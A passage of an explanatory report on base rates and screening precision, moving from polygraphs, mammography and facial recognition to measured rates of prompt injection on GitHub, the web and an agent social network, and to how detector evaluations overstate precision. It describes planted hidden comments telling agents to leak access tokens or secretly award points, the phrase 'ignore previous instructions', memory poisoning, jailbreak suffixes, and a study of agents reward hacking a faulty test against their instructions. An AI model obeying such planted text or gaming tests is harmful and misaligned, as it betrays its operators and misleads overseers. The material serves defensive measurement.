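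Real results would probably be worse than the table shows. The committee thought an index of 0.90 was more than a polygraph could achieve in practice. All 57 studies it used to estimate accuracy asked about specific incidents, typically staged crimes. Screening questions are vaguer, so an employee asked about ever having revealed classified information may not know whether some old conversation counts. Nervousness about the test can also produce the same physical signs as lying.

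### Deterrence and confessions

Defenders of the polygraph can reply that its main purpose is to deter spying and prompt confessions, rather than to catch spies through their physical reactions. The prospect of a test may discourage employees from spying or spies from applying, and some people confess during the interview. The committee considered both benefits likely, but recognized that they come from people's belief in the test and so don't require it to be accurate.

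Testing plausibly deters spying, but the effect is hard to measure. The committee was struck by how little scientific evidence there was about what produces deterrence, and called for research. A convincing study would compare similar workplaces with and without testing, and would need a way to discover spying that didn't depend on the test. The test would deter fewer people if everyone knew that nobody ever failed it. It can also put off loyal applicants who fear a false alarm.

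Confessions are better evidence than physical reactions because investigators can check them. They might separate spies from loyal employees who fail the polygraph, but only if spies confess, and the available counts don't show whether they do. The National Research Council cites a Defense Department report on 8,784 counterintelligence examinations, in which 290 people "gave significant responses and/or provided substantive information." That total combines physical reactions with admissions and doesn't show how serious the admissions were. Employees may confess to minor lapses that have little to do with espionage.

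Neither reply addresses the hardest case, a spy who isn't deterred and doesn't confess. Robert Hanssen spied for years while working at the FBI. The committee judged that three tests of the kind the FBI later adopted would probably not have exposed him before he did considerable damage. Low failure rates at several agencies suggested lenient thresholds, which most spies would pass. Such a program might still be worthwhile for deterrence and confessions, but only if nobody relaxes other precautions because an employee has passed.

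### Live facial recognition in London

London's Metropolitan Police runs a newer security program that has almost no false alarms, even though its targets are rarer than the spies in the committee's example. The police place cameras in busy streets, and software compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, which usually held 17,000 to 18,000 people in the first half of 2026. When the software finds a close enough match, it alerts nearby officers, who decide whether to stop the person.

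The Metropolitan Police's log of every live facial recognition deployment, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), lists 178 deployments from January to June. In total, they scanned about 3 million faces and produced 1,674 alerts. The force recorded only 10 of those alerts as false, so precision was above 99%. About 30 more are listed as true but unconfirmed, and even if all of them were wrong, precision would still be about 98%.

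Only about 1 face in 1,800 produced a true alert, but precision is high because the software wrongly flagged only about 1 face in 300,000, whereas Germany's doctors wrongly recall about 1 healthy woman in 29. The police also have an easier task, because their software looks for a resemblance to particular photographs, while a polygraph examiner tries to infer what someone is hiding.

The log does not record people on the watchlist who walked past without setting off an alert. A stricter matching threshold would reduce false alarms and increase misses, as it does with the polygraph. Without a count of misses, nobody can tell from these figures whether the system matches faces accurately or avoids false alarms by missing many people on the watchlist.

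An alert here counts as "true" if the person flagged is on the watchlist, even if that person is not dangerous. About half of the alerts led to an arrest, and more than a third led to no action. Big Brother Watch (2025), a group that campaigns against the technology, objected that the police were not seeking to arrest most of the people flagged in the previous year.

Facial recognition at London's railway stations shows that precision can fall sharply even when false alarms stay rare. British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces and got one false alert and no true ones, according to a June 2026 news report relayed by Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). The false-alarm rate seems about the same as on the streets, though this estimate rests on a single error. At the Metropolitan Police's rate, the scans would have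 produced around 180 true alerts. The transport police may have used a different watchlist, a stricter threshold or different software, or very few people on the list may have passed the cameras.

The few errors may also fall unevenly across racial groups. BBC News' *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that the Metropolitan Police's system wrongly flagged 10 people between September 2024 and September 2025, and that eight of them were black. Police did not stop four of the ten and arrested none. The imbalance is large enough to need an explanation, even though ten cases are too few for a reliable comparison, which would also require knowing how many of the scanned faces belonged to black people.

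Big Brother Watch also objects to scanning millions of people at all. Better precision doesn't answer that objection, because the scanning affects everyone who walks past, whether or not there is an alert.

### Five conditions for screening rare cases

Precision alone doesn't settle whether a screening program is worth having. Mammography is useful with a precision of 15%, while a polygraph program at 5% would miss most of the spies and still have no good way to identify the ones it flagged. Five conditions account for much of the difference between the programs:

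| Condition | Mammography | Polygraph screening | Live facial recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone has measured the base rate | Yes | No | Only a minimum |
| A better second test exists | Yes, a biopsy | No | Yes, an identity check |
| A false alarm costs little | Usually | No | Usually |
| Errors come to light | Yes, though some take years | Rarely | False alarms do, misses don't |
| The target can't adapt | Yes | No | No |

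The follow-up test matters most. The National Research Council observed that doctors occasionally use an imperfect test to screen for something very rare, but only when the test is far better than the polygraph or a more accurate one is available for people who test positive. No such follow-up existed for people who failed the polygraph. An agency using the sensitive threshold would have to investigate 1,606 people to find eight spies, and an investigation that finds nothing doesn't prove that an employee is loyal.

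A better first test alone wouldn't solve this. If a spy detector missed no one and had the same false-alarm rate as Germany's mammogram readers, it would flag all 10 spies and about 340 loyal people among the 10,000 employees, for a precision of 3%. Doctors with 350 such patients could examine them further and do biopsies where necessary, but the security agency has no test comparable to a biopsy to tell which of its 350 suspects are spies.

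How many false alarms a program can tolerate depends on how much harm each one does. In Germany, 85% of recalled women who came for further tests had their result within a week of starting them. The wait may be frightening, but most of the women get good news. An employee who fails a polygraph may have no similarly quick way to be cleared. At one point the CIA had several hundred unresolved cases, according to a 2002 commission on FBI security headed by William Webster, a former director of the bureau. The officers were in effect suspended, some of them for years, and morale suffered badly.

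The employer also loses the work of people it trained. The National Research Council therefore thought a sensitive threshold was easier to justify for job applicants than for existing staff, and easier for baggage screeners than for nuclear physicists, because physicists are harder to replace.

Webster's commission recommended testing only the staff who could pose the greatest risk to national security. This would reduce the number of false alarms, but it would raise precision only if those staff were more likely to be spies. Access to important secrets increases the damage an employee could do, but not necessarily the chance that the employee is a spy. Older women, by contrast, are a better group to screen for breast cancer because they are more likely to have it.

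The base rate is well documented for breast cancer. German cancer registries record about 259 new invasive breast cancers a year for every 100,000 women in their early fifties, and 350 for those in their late sixties. The base rate for spies can only be guessed. The committee noted that one major spy had been discovered among perhaps 100,000 agents in the FBI's history. Even if there had been ten, the base rate would be 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the rate in the committee's table. The sensitive test would then flag about 2,000 loyal employees for every spy it caught. In London, the true alerts show that at least 1 face in 1,800 belonged to someone on the watchlist, but the real share depends on how many watchlisted people the cameras missed.

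Programs can correct only the errors they discover. A biopsy reveals a false recall within days or weeks. A missed cancer usually takes longer to appear, so German registries check whether women with a clear mammogram were diagnosed with breast cancer in the next two years. Some of those cancers are new, while others were visible in the original images but doctors overlooked them. All the reports take at least four years after the screening to arrive, and some German states have not yet passed the laws needed for the check, so even the German program lacks a reliable national figure for the cancers it misses.

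The polygraph has nothing comparable. A spy who passes has good reason to keep quiet, and a loyal employee who fails may never be able to prove their loyalty. Facial recognition is in between. An officer can discover a mistaken identity by talking to the person, but someone the cameras miss walks on unnoticed.

Unlike tumors, people can change their behavior in response to screening. Someone on the watchlist could avoid a street with police cameras. There is little sign of this in Croydon, where the Metropolitan Police repeatedly returned to the same shopping street. Five deployments there in January 2026 produced 63 alerts from about 95,000 faces, and three in August produced 53 from about 72,000, a slightly higher rate. However, the watchlist had grown in the meantime, which may have raised the rate, and the log doesn't record people who stay away.

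People can deliberately change every physical sign that a polygraph measures, and in some laboratory studies this enabled liars to pass. No one knew whether they could also fool an examiner trained to look for such tricks. The committee's conclusion that polygraphs do better than chance applies only to people who have not been trained to beat the test. It may not hold for professional spies, who have more reason than most people to prepare and whom the agencies most want to catch.

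## How rare hostile content and components are where AI agents work

Hostile content is more common in some of the places where AI agents work than in others, just as breast cancer is more common among older women. An agent that sorts bug reports for a famous software project has a different base rate from one that summarizes recipes, and the only way to find either rate is to count how many of the items that agent encounters are hostile.

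Researchers published several large counts of hostile content and components in 2026. The counts cover the public web and some open multi-agent settings, which agents built and run by strangers can enter without prior approval. Most concern prompt injection, which is text planted to steer an AI system that reads it. Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as a single stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart.

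### 43 attacks in 142.7 million items

Many projects on GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code, use AI agents to sort bug reports, review proposed changes and answer contributors. Anyone with an account can file an issue (a bug report or a request), and the project's agents will read it.

In July 2026 somebody filed an ordinary-looking bug report with Gemini CLI, a Google project. Its raw text included a comment that GitHub does not display to people reading the page. The comment was disguised as a maintenance notice for the agent that looks for duplicate reports, and contained instructions to copy a secret access token somewhere it could leak from.

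In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) tried to count hidden prompt injections. They collected all 95 million public issues and pull requests (proposed code changes) that people and programs created on GitHub from June to September 2026. They added about 48 million more items, including comments, from a public archive going back to August 2025.

A simple program picked out items containing text that GitHub hides from human readers and discarded the markers that well-known bots leave. A fast language model then screened the remaining 4.9 million items, with instructions to flag anything doubtful. A stronger model re-examined each flagged item and either rejected it or labeled it an attack or one of two milder kinds of instruction.

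Next, Nakibly and Babo removed items whose hidden text came entirely from a project's own forms. GitHub copies a form's hidden guidance into every issue or pull request filed with it, so the person filing didn't write it. The removed items made up 60% of what the stronger model had kept. Reviewers then examined all 5,251 remaining items by hand and confirmed 43 attacks.

| Stage | Items | Confirmed attacks among them |
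|---|---|---|
| Everything collected | 142,716,078 | 1 in 3.3 million |
| Contains hidden text | 4,902,477 | 1 in 114,000 |
| Flagged by the fast model | 34,448 | 1 in 801 |
| Kept by the stronger model | 13,141 | 1 in 306 |
| Left after removing form text | 5,251 | 1 in 122 |
| Labeled "attack" by the stronger model | 1,019 | 1 in 32 |

Of the 43 attacks, 19 were attempts to steal secrets such as passwords and access tokens, 16 were attempts to use the agent for a side job, and 8 were attempts to forge its verdict on an issue or a change. One side job, hidden in a feature request for a small game bot, was for the coding agent to award the requester a million points whenever someone used a certain command, and to keep this secret during review.

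Most of the hidden text that people write for AI systems is not hostile. The reviewers confirmed 2,281 hidden texts of all kinds, about 16 per million items. Two thirds were notes that projects use to coordinate their own agents. Others included instructions for an AI reviewer to write in Japanese and for agents not to fill in the part of a form meant for a human.

### A tiny false-alarm rate and 97% false alarms

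The stronger model labeled 1,019 of the remaining items as attacks, but only 32 were. The other 987, or 97% of the attack labels, were false alarms, even though the false-alarm rate across the 142.7 million items at the start of the process was about 7 per million.

The GitHub process correctly labeled 32 of the 43 known attacks, or 74%, and meets Axelsson's requirement of at least 70% detection and at most 10 false alarms per million benign cases. Its likelihood ratio is about 108,000, compared with 99 for the detector in the million-counterpart example. But attacks on GitHub were about 66 times rarer than at Axelsson's hypothetical site, so for half of its attack labels to be right, the process could have raised only 32 false alarms, or 1 for every 4.5 million items.

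The figure of 7 per million is the false-alarm rate for the entire chain of filters. If only the items with hidden text count as screened, the same 987 mistakes give a rate of about 1 in 5,000. The check for form text had removed 7,890 items before this count, and the stronger model may have labeled some of those as attacks. An agent that used the same models without the check would probably get more false alarms.

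The instruction to flag anything doubtful also reduced misses but added false alarms, so a stricter first stage might have given better precision. However, nobody knows how many attacks the models still missed, because the reviewers saw only what the models had kept. The 74% detection rate is therefore probably too high. The count also leaves out attacks written in plain sight, so the true number of attacks on GitHub is higher than 43.

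Some labels depend on what the researchers chose to count as hostile. They excluded hostile-looking text that owners had planted in their own projects to test their agents, as well as 11 harmless security tests by other people. They counted six attempts to send data to services that security researchers often use to prove that an attack works, because a real attacker could use the same services.

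An attack also has to succeed to do damage. Nakibly and Babo replayed all 43 attacks against five current models with simulated tools. Four carried out none of the attacks, and the fifth, a small and fast model, carried out 8 at least in part. If only those 8 count as hostile, the base rate drops to about 1 in 18 million. The replay gave each model a single turn and only approximated the projects' real agents, so the number that would succeed in practice could be higher or lower.

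### Prompt injection on the web

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for prompt injections on the public web. They searched 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 telltale phrases such as "ignore previous instructions," and found 27,860 matches. Two reviewers checked the matches, judging similar ones as a group, and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages.

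That is about 8 pages per million, or 1 in 124,000. The pages belonged to 285 hosts (roughly, websites) out of 24.8 million, or 1 in 87,000. Khodayari and colleagues also report a larger total of 15,387 injections, but it includes about 3,300 found by searching two other services for the telltale phrases. Those can't contribute to a base rate because there is no count of the harmless pages those services covered. Nakibly and Babo overlook this when they put the web's rate at 13 per million.

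The site's operator had inserted the injection in about 80% of cases. One decision by an operator can affect a thousand pages, so it makes more sense to count hosts rather than pages in these cases. Counting pages is more informative on a job board, where each advertisement may have a different author.

Sites used many of the injections to defend against AI systems that copy their content. In the larger total, 4,093 were meant to protect personal or copyrighted material and 3,096 to expose automated visitors. More than half were meant to disrupt the reader, for example with a request for random numbers. Only 13 injections, on 10 pages, were meant to extract secrets or hidden instructions. If only those count as hostile, the base rate is at most 1 page in 120 million.

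These figures are lower bounds because the search looked only for known English phrases in text. It could not find an injection that a site shows only to AI agents.

### A social network for agents

The highest rate comes from Moltbook, a discussion site where AI agents post and reply to one another. 10a Labs' *When Agents Talk* (2026) covers 228,684 posts from more than 39,500 accounts over 17 days in January and February 2026. A language model classified 18.28% of the posts as toxic, manipulative or malicious.

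1.48% were in the malicious class, which was meant for scams, theft of passwords and keys, and attempts to make an agent run harmful commands. One post offered free access to an expensive AI model through a server that could have recorded everything the agent sent. Another asked other agents for their secret keys.

The next table compares these counts. Its last column gives the precision the detector from the million-counterpart example would have in each place if it kept its 99% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate.

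| What counts as hostile | Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden attack in a GitHub issue, pull request or comment | 1 in 3.3 million | 0.003% |
| Web page with a prompt injection | 1 in 124,000 | 0.08% |
| Website with a prompt injection | 1 in 87,000 | 0.1% |
| Any hidden text for AI systems on GitHub | 1 in 63,000 | 0.2% |
| Malicious post on Moltbook | 1 in 68 | 60% |
| Toxic, manipulative or malicious post on Moltbook | 1 in 5.5 | 96% |

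An alarm from this detector would nearly always be right in the last row and almost never in the first. Whether the table shows that Moltbook is tens of thousands of times more dangerous than GitHub depends on what the researchers counted.

### Why the rates differ so much

Part of the gap comes from differing definitions. Excluding the toxic and manipulative posts reduces the Moltbook rate by a factor of 12. Counting only attacks, rather than all hidden text meant for AI systems, reduces the GitHub rate by a factor of 53.

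The difference is even larger for skills, which are packages of instructions and code that users add to an AI agent. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found at least one "vulnerability" in 26.1% of skills from two public collections, but its definition of vulnerability included careless programming. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined a larger sample from the same collections and confirmed deliberate malice in only 0.16%.

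The rate of hostile content also depends on whether one counts posts or accounts. On January 31, 2026, two Moltbook accounts that probably had the same operator published 7,179 spam posts, 4,999 of them within a single minute. If the classifier flagged them all, they make up 17% of the harmful posts in the study. They are a serious problem for an agent that reads every post, but an agent deciding which accounts to deal with needs to avoid only two out of 39,500. The spam came before Moltbook introduced a test for accounts that want to post, so the rate in later months may be different.

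The GitHub count has a similar cluster. One account filed 11 of the 43 attacks on a single day, each in a different project that the account owned, as bait for any agent that offered to help.

Finally, the studies differ in how carefully they checked their labels. People examined all of the last 5,251 items from GitHub. The Moltbook study accepted a language model's labels for nearly 38,000 toxic and manipulative posts. Reviewers checked about 400 posts from all the classes, and they disagreed with the model most often about which posts were manipulative, by far the largest harmful class. If Nakibly and Babo had accepted their model's attack labels in the same way, they would have reported 24 times as many attacks.

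A security expert reviewed the Moltbook posts labeled malicious, which makes the 1.48% figure more trustworthy. But about 5% of those posts are predictions that civilization will collapse, all from two accounts. These hardly fit 10a Labs' definition of malicious posts, which requires technical exploitation or a scam.

Some of the gap is probably real. Attackers on Moltbook have an audience of agents, many of which can install software or run commands, while most text on GitHub has nothing to do with AI. But nobody has measured both places using the same definition, unit and standard of proof, so the size of the real difference is unknown.

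### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

Checking every alarm by hand takes a lot of work. It would be much easier to run a detector over a large sample and correct the share it flags for its known error rates. Epidemiologists do this with imperfect medical tests, using a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978.

Write *s* for the share of cases that the detector flags and, as before, *b* for the base rate, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate. The flagged share consists of hostile cases that the detector caught and benign cases that it flagged by mistake:

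$$s = b \times d + (1 - b) \times f$$

Solving this for the base rate gives the Rogan-Gladen estimate:

$$b = \frac{s - f}{d - f}$$

The numerator subtracts the false alarms expected if every case were benign. The denominator corrects for the hostile cases the detector misses and for the numerator subtracting slightly too many false alarms.

Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, apply the formula to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, had a positive rapid test for HIV. In a separate study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infected people and wrongly flagged 1 of 32 uninfected ones. That makes the detection rate 94.1% and the false-alarm rate 3.1%, so the estimate is:

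$$b = \frac{0.053 - 0.031}{0.941 - 0.031} \approx 0.024$$

The corrected rate is 2.4%, less than half the raw rate. But its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with no infections. About four fifths of the variance comes from the false-alarm rate, which was estimated from a single mistake among 32 people. If the test had wrongly flagged two of the 32, the false-alarm rate would have been 6.3%, and the formula would have given an impossible base rate of minus 1%.

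The correction fails like this whenever false alarms alone could explain the flagged share. For example, in a Covid-19 antibody survey in Santa Clara County, California, about 1.5% of participants tested positive, and the test had wrongly flagged about 0.5% of people known never to have had the disease. The formula puts the true rate at a little over 1%, but *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) shows that a rate of zero was statistically plausible, because the false-alarm rate could have been high enough to produce all the positives. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) reanalyzes the survey and finds a second peak of probability at zero. Common sense ruled out a county with no infections, but we have no such background knowledge about hostile agents.

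Estimating the base rate is much harder with a detector of rare hostile agents than with the antibody test. The detector in the million-counterpart example flags 1.0098% of counterparts. The formula correctly gives a base rate of 0.01% if the false-alarm rate is 1%, but a negative number if it is 1.01%. To measure the false-alarm rate with a standard error of half the base rate, someone would have to test the detector on about 4 million counterparts known to be benign.

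The formula also requires that the error rates hold where the detector is used, and they often don't. On the web, 43% of the matches for telltale phrases were genuine injections. Nakibly and Babo searched a month of GitHub data for a similar list of phrases, and after some automatic filtering only 7 of 123 matches were genuine. Programmers on GitHub discuss prompt injection, quote examples of it in reports and write tests against it, so harmless text there contains the same phrases.

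When hostility is very rare, checking each alarm individually is a safer way to estimate the base rate. The false-alarm rate is then no longer needed, and only missed attacks can cause error. If the filters on GitHub missed half of all hidden attacks, the true base rate would be 1 in 1.7 million rather than 1 in 3.3 million. That is an error of a factor of two, compared with a factor of 24 from trusting the model's labels. But the method works only if there are few enough alarms to check and the person checking can tell which are true.

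### Choosing the right population

Even an accurate average attack rate can be wrong for a particular agent, because attacks can be unevenly spread. Of the 43 attacks on GitHub, 39 were in issues, which outsiders can easily create and agents often read first. None were in comments, although the study's coverage of comments was thin. More than half of the 43 targeted a specific agent that the project ran, and 19 were in projects belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic.

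Gemini CLI received four of the attacks. GitHub numbers the items in each project consecutively, and the fourth attack was number 28,901, so at least 1 in about 7,200 of the project's items up to then was an attack. That is about 460 times the average across GitHub.

At the site-wide base rate, an item that the GitHub process labels as an attack has a 3% chance of being one. At the base rate for Gemini CLI, with the same error rates, that chance rises to about 94%.

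The second figure is probably too high. It comes from one of the most heavily attacked projects, picked after the fact, and it depends on only four attacks. The false-alarm rate may also be higher there, since people who work on an AI tool are more likely to write harmless text that resembles an attack. Still, the average for all of GitHub would be a very poor estimate for the agent that sorts issues for Gemini CLI.

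A base rate can also be too high for the content an agent reads. A project's own maintainers write its front page, or README. Nakibly and Babo found attacks in the READMEs of only four of the 2 million most popular projects, and two of those were copies of the others. They found none in 250,000 newly created projects. A base rate taken from the issues of famous projects should therefore not be used for an agent that reads only READMEs.

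Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates of injection among the 10,000 most visited websites than among those ranked between 100,000 and 1 million, so popularity doesn't raise the risk everywhere.

A narrow population fits an agent's situation better but contains fewer cases to count. The complete part of the GitHub data has 15 attacks in June, then 5, 8 and 4 in the following months. Most of the June attacks came from the single account with 11 bait issues, and without that account there is no clear trend.

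The share of items that are hostile can also differ from the share of an agent's encounters that are with hostile items. In November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online with their hidden text intact, some in issues that the maintainers had already closed. An agent that searches old issues for similar bugs could encounter the same attack many times.

### Bad behavior in clusters

The base rate can also vary within a single group of agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) set up 12 networks of 256 AI agents to study how cheating spreads. The agents worked on programming problems with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass, and their instructions forbade cheating. Each agent could see the previous work of six neighbors. In each network, Vaid planted one cheater and 64 agents that always submitted honest work.

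On the first problem, 11% of the agents cheated in the round after the planted cheat. If the honest agents stayed silent, the share rose to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

These agents cheated on a test but weren't trying to harm anyone. The pattern may also not be universal. The network experiment used only one model, and a different model that Vaid tested in smaller teams never cheated. None of the agents in the networks cheated on a second problem. But if hostility clusters in the same way, for instance because one compromised agent passes harmful instructions to its contacts, then the behavior of a counterpart's neighbors is evidence about whether the counterpart is hostile.

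Suppose an agent uses the detector with a likelihood ratio of 99 to look for cheats in such a network. An alarm has a 67% chance of being right if the flagged agent has no cheating neighbors, and a 99% chance if it has one. Using a single base rate for the whole network would give the wrong probability in both cases.

Clustering also makes small samples unreliable. An agent that has dealt with 100 honest counterparts from one cluster has learned little about the counterparts in another.

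### How screening changes the base rate

Because hostile agents can adapt to screening, the base rate depends partly on the screening. Game theorists study this with inspection games. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) describes a simple one between an inspector and a citizen who may commit a crime. The same game fits a screening agent and a counterpart that may attack it.

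The screening agent loses *k* by inspecting a counterpart and gains *r*, which is greater than *k*, by catching an attacker. A counterpart gains *g* by attacking, but if the agent inspects it, it also incurs a penalty *p*, which is greater than *g*. In this version, an inspection always exposes an attacker.

If the agent inspected everyone, attacking would not pay and the attacks would stop. Inspections would then be a waste of effort, so the agent would give them up, and attacking would pay again. The only stable outcome is for some counterparts to attack and for the agent to inspect some of them. Let *x* be the share that attack and *y* the share that the agent inspects. Neither side can gain by changing its behavior when:

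$$x \times r - k = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad g - y \times p = 0$$

This gives a base rate of *k*/*r* and an inspection rate of *g*/*p*. The base rate depends only on the inspector's costs and rewards. If an inspection costs 1 and catching an attacker is worth 20, then 1 counterpart in 20 attacks. Doubling the penalty doesn't change that, because the inspector then inspects half as often. Reducing the cost of an inspection to a tenth reduces the share of attackers to a tenth.

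Suppose the agent now has a detector and inspects only counterparts that set off an alarm. Acting on an alarm is worthwhile if precision is higher than *k*/*r*, which is 5% in this example. Above 5%, the agent follows up every alarm, so attacking is no longer worthwhile and the base rate falls, which lowers precision. Below 5%, the agent ignores alarms, so attackers return and precision rises. Precision therefore settles at 5%, however good the detector is.

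A better detector still helps, because it leaves fewer attackers. Raising the likelihood ratio from 99 to 990 lowers the base rate at which attacks settle from about 1 in 1,900 to about 1 in 19,000. Precision stays the same, so it doesn't reflect this improvement.

This fails if the detector's detection rate is below *g*/*p*, because attackers then expect to gain even when the agent follows up every alarm. Attackers become more common until it is worth inspecting counterparts that raised no alarm, and the base rate ends up higher than it would be without a detector.

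*The value of intrusion detection systems in information technology security architecture* reaches similar conclusions with a model of a company and its hackers. The company benefits from a detector only when the detection rate is above a critical value, which depends on the hackers' costs and benefits. A detector above that value helps by deterring hackers rather than by catching more of them, while one below it encourages them.

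Screening is unlikely to eliminate attacks in such a game. Some violations also continue in the version covered by *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013), where inspections sometimes miss a violation. An inspector can do better by committing to a plan in advance. In the games in *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), an inspector with a limited number of inspections who can commit to a random schedule keeps the other side honest as long as any inspections remain.

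All these models assume that attackers know the odds, choose freely and have something to lose. A hijacked counterpart doesn't choose to attack, so a penalty may not deter whoever controls it. The GitHub attackers seem to have had little to fear, since only one of the projects they targeted removed the attack.

Attackers can also respond to screening by changing their methods. One filed the same request twice on GitHub, altering characters the second time to get past filters. Nine of the 43 attacks named the target agent's real tools or output settings, so the attackers had evidently studied how the agent worked. Such adaptations can reduce the share of attacks a detector catches even if the base rate stays the same.

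## Why standard tests overstate detectors of hostile agents

Nakibly and Babo ran their models on 142.7 million real items from GitHub, so they could see that 97% of the attack labels were false. Developers usually test a detector on only a few thousand examples, many of them attacks. A detector can do very well on such a test and still raise mostly false alarms on ordinary traffic.

### From a balanced test to rare attacks

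A detector gives each case a score and raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold. Researchers test it on cases already known to be hostile or benign and summarize its right and wrong verdicts in a few standard measures. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of attacks on web pages, uses precision, accuracy, the false-alarm rate, recall (another name for the detection rate) and F1. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only if both are.

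Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested detectors that look for agents acting on planted instructions. One of them caught 77.1% of the hijacked sessions and wrongly flagged 19.2% of the others. With those error rates, the measures depend on the share of hijacked sessions like this:

| | Half of sessions hijacked | 2% of sessions hijacked |
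|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 77% | 77% |
| False-alarm rate | 19% | 19% |
| Accuracy | 79% | 81% |
| F1 | 79% | 14% |
| Precision | 80% | 8% |

The detector is the same in both columns. Its accuracy is slightly higher in the second because it classifies benign sessions a little more reliably than hijacked ones, and a larger share of the sessions in that column are benign.

Readers who know a detector's two error rates can use Bayes' rule to calculate its precision at any base rate. If a paper reports only the precision on its test set, they can use the odds form of the rule. Dividing the odds that an alarm was true by the test's ratio of hostile to benign cases gives the likelihood ratio, which they can use to calculate precision at any other base rate.

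For example, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalTool*, built a test collection of 7,027 malicious tools for AI agents and 4,846 benign ones. The existing scanners they tried missed many malicious tools and flagged many benign ones. Suppose a better scanner reached a precision of 90% on this collection. It would raise nine true alarms for each false one, but the collection already has 1.45 malicious tools for each benign one, so an alarm multiplies the odds of malice by only 6.2 (the likelihood ratio). In the skill collections where *Do Not Mention This to the User* confirmed malice in 0.16% of skills, the same scanner would have a precision of about 1%.

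A test in which half the cases are hostile can also favor the wrong detector. Suppose detector A catches 95% of attacks and flags 10% of benign cases, while detector B catches 70% and flags 0.1%. On that test, A has the higher F1, 93% to B's 82%. If 1 case in 1,000 is hostile, A's F1 falls to 2% and B's to 52%.

A balanced test can still show which detector's alarms are more trustworthy, because the order of detectors by likelihood ratio is the same at any base rate. *HALLMARK* (2026) makes this point about language models that check citations, a task with no attacker. At a base rate of 2%, GPT-5.1 had a precision of 4.0%. Two models that caught at least 89% of the bad citations had a precision below 3%, because they flagged so many good ones.

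### What AUROC hides

Many papers report AUROC, the measure that the polygraph committee used. It lets researchers compare detectors without choosing a threshold. Because it compares one hostile case with one benign case at a time, it is the same whether half of the cases are hostile or 1 in 10,000, so it does not measure precision.

*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) gives the example of a defense against callers who use deepfakes to impersonate someone. When attacks drop from 1% to 0.01% of calls, the defense's precision falls from 47.6% to 0.9%, but its AUROC stays the same.

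AUROC also covers every threshold, including those that would flag too many benign cases to be useful. If every attack scores higher than 94% of benign cases but lower than the other 6%, AUROC is 0.94, yet the detector catches no attacks if it is allowed to flag at most 5% of benign cases.

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. One detector had an AUROC of 0.942 for a family of attacks that add a specially chosen string of text to a harmful request. It caught only 11.4% of these attacks at a threshold that flagged 5.4% of benign prompts, but all of them at a threshold that flagged 7.6%. The study covered four detectors that read a model's internal activity. At a false-alarm rate of about 1%, none caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average, although average AUROC reached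 0.962.

The gap is sometimes smaller. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports a monitor for AI agents with an AUROC of 0.957 that caught 64% of its targets with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. But if that rate were 5% and 1 in 1,000 cases were hostile, about 1% of the cases it flagged would be hostile.

### Eleven evaluations and a 2% attack rate

Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors that examine what an agent did, usually from a record of its tool calls. In test sets with both benign and anomalous cases, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the total. None of the evaluations varied that share, and six did not test on data from a second source. The audit was not a systematic review, so it may have missed better evaluations.

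Abbasi and colleagues ran their own tests on AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 agent sessions written by a language model. The detector in the first table is a simple statistical model that uses how often an agent called each tool, along with features such as the length of the session. They set its threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data, then calculated its precision at a base rate of 2%.

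The detector's AUROC was a respectable 0.879, but its precision was 7.6%, or 12.2 false alarms for every true one. In 1,000 sessions, it would raise about 203 alarms, of which about 15 would be true. It would miss another 5 hijacked sessions. At a base rate of 0.1%, its precision would fall to 0.4%.

A small neural network that reads the order of the tool calls did better, with an AUROC of 0.936 and a precision of 23.8%, but it missed almost a third of the attacks. The 2% base rate is assumed, not measured. The counts from GitHub and the web suggest attacks may be much rarer in some places, though those counts cover messages and pages rather than successfully hijacked sessions.

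### Benign cases that look hostile

Precision also depends on which benign sessions are in the test. In this one, 27% of them were hard negatives, which closely resemble hostile sessions. The simple detector wrongly flagged 38.7% of the hard negatives, compared with 11.8% of ordinary benign sessions. At the same 2% base rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all the benign sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives. Two honestly run tests of the same detector on the same attacks could therefore give precision figures that differ by a factor of three.

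Leaving out hard negatives, the benign cases that most resemble attacks, can make a useless detector look excellent. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, studied attacks that plant malicious content in an agent's memory, which the agent later retrieves and which leads it to send information to the attacker. A detector that looked for a memory lookup followed by a message reached an AUROC of 0.99, but the test compared successful attacks with failed ones and left out benign agents that perform the same sequence.

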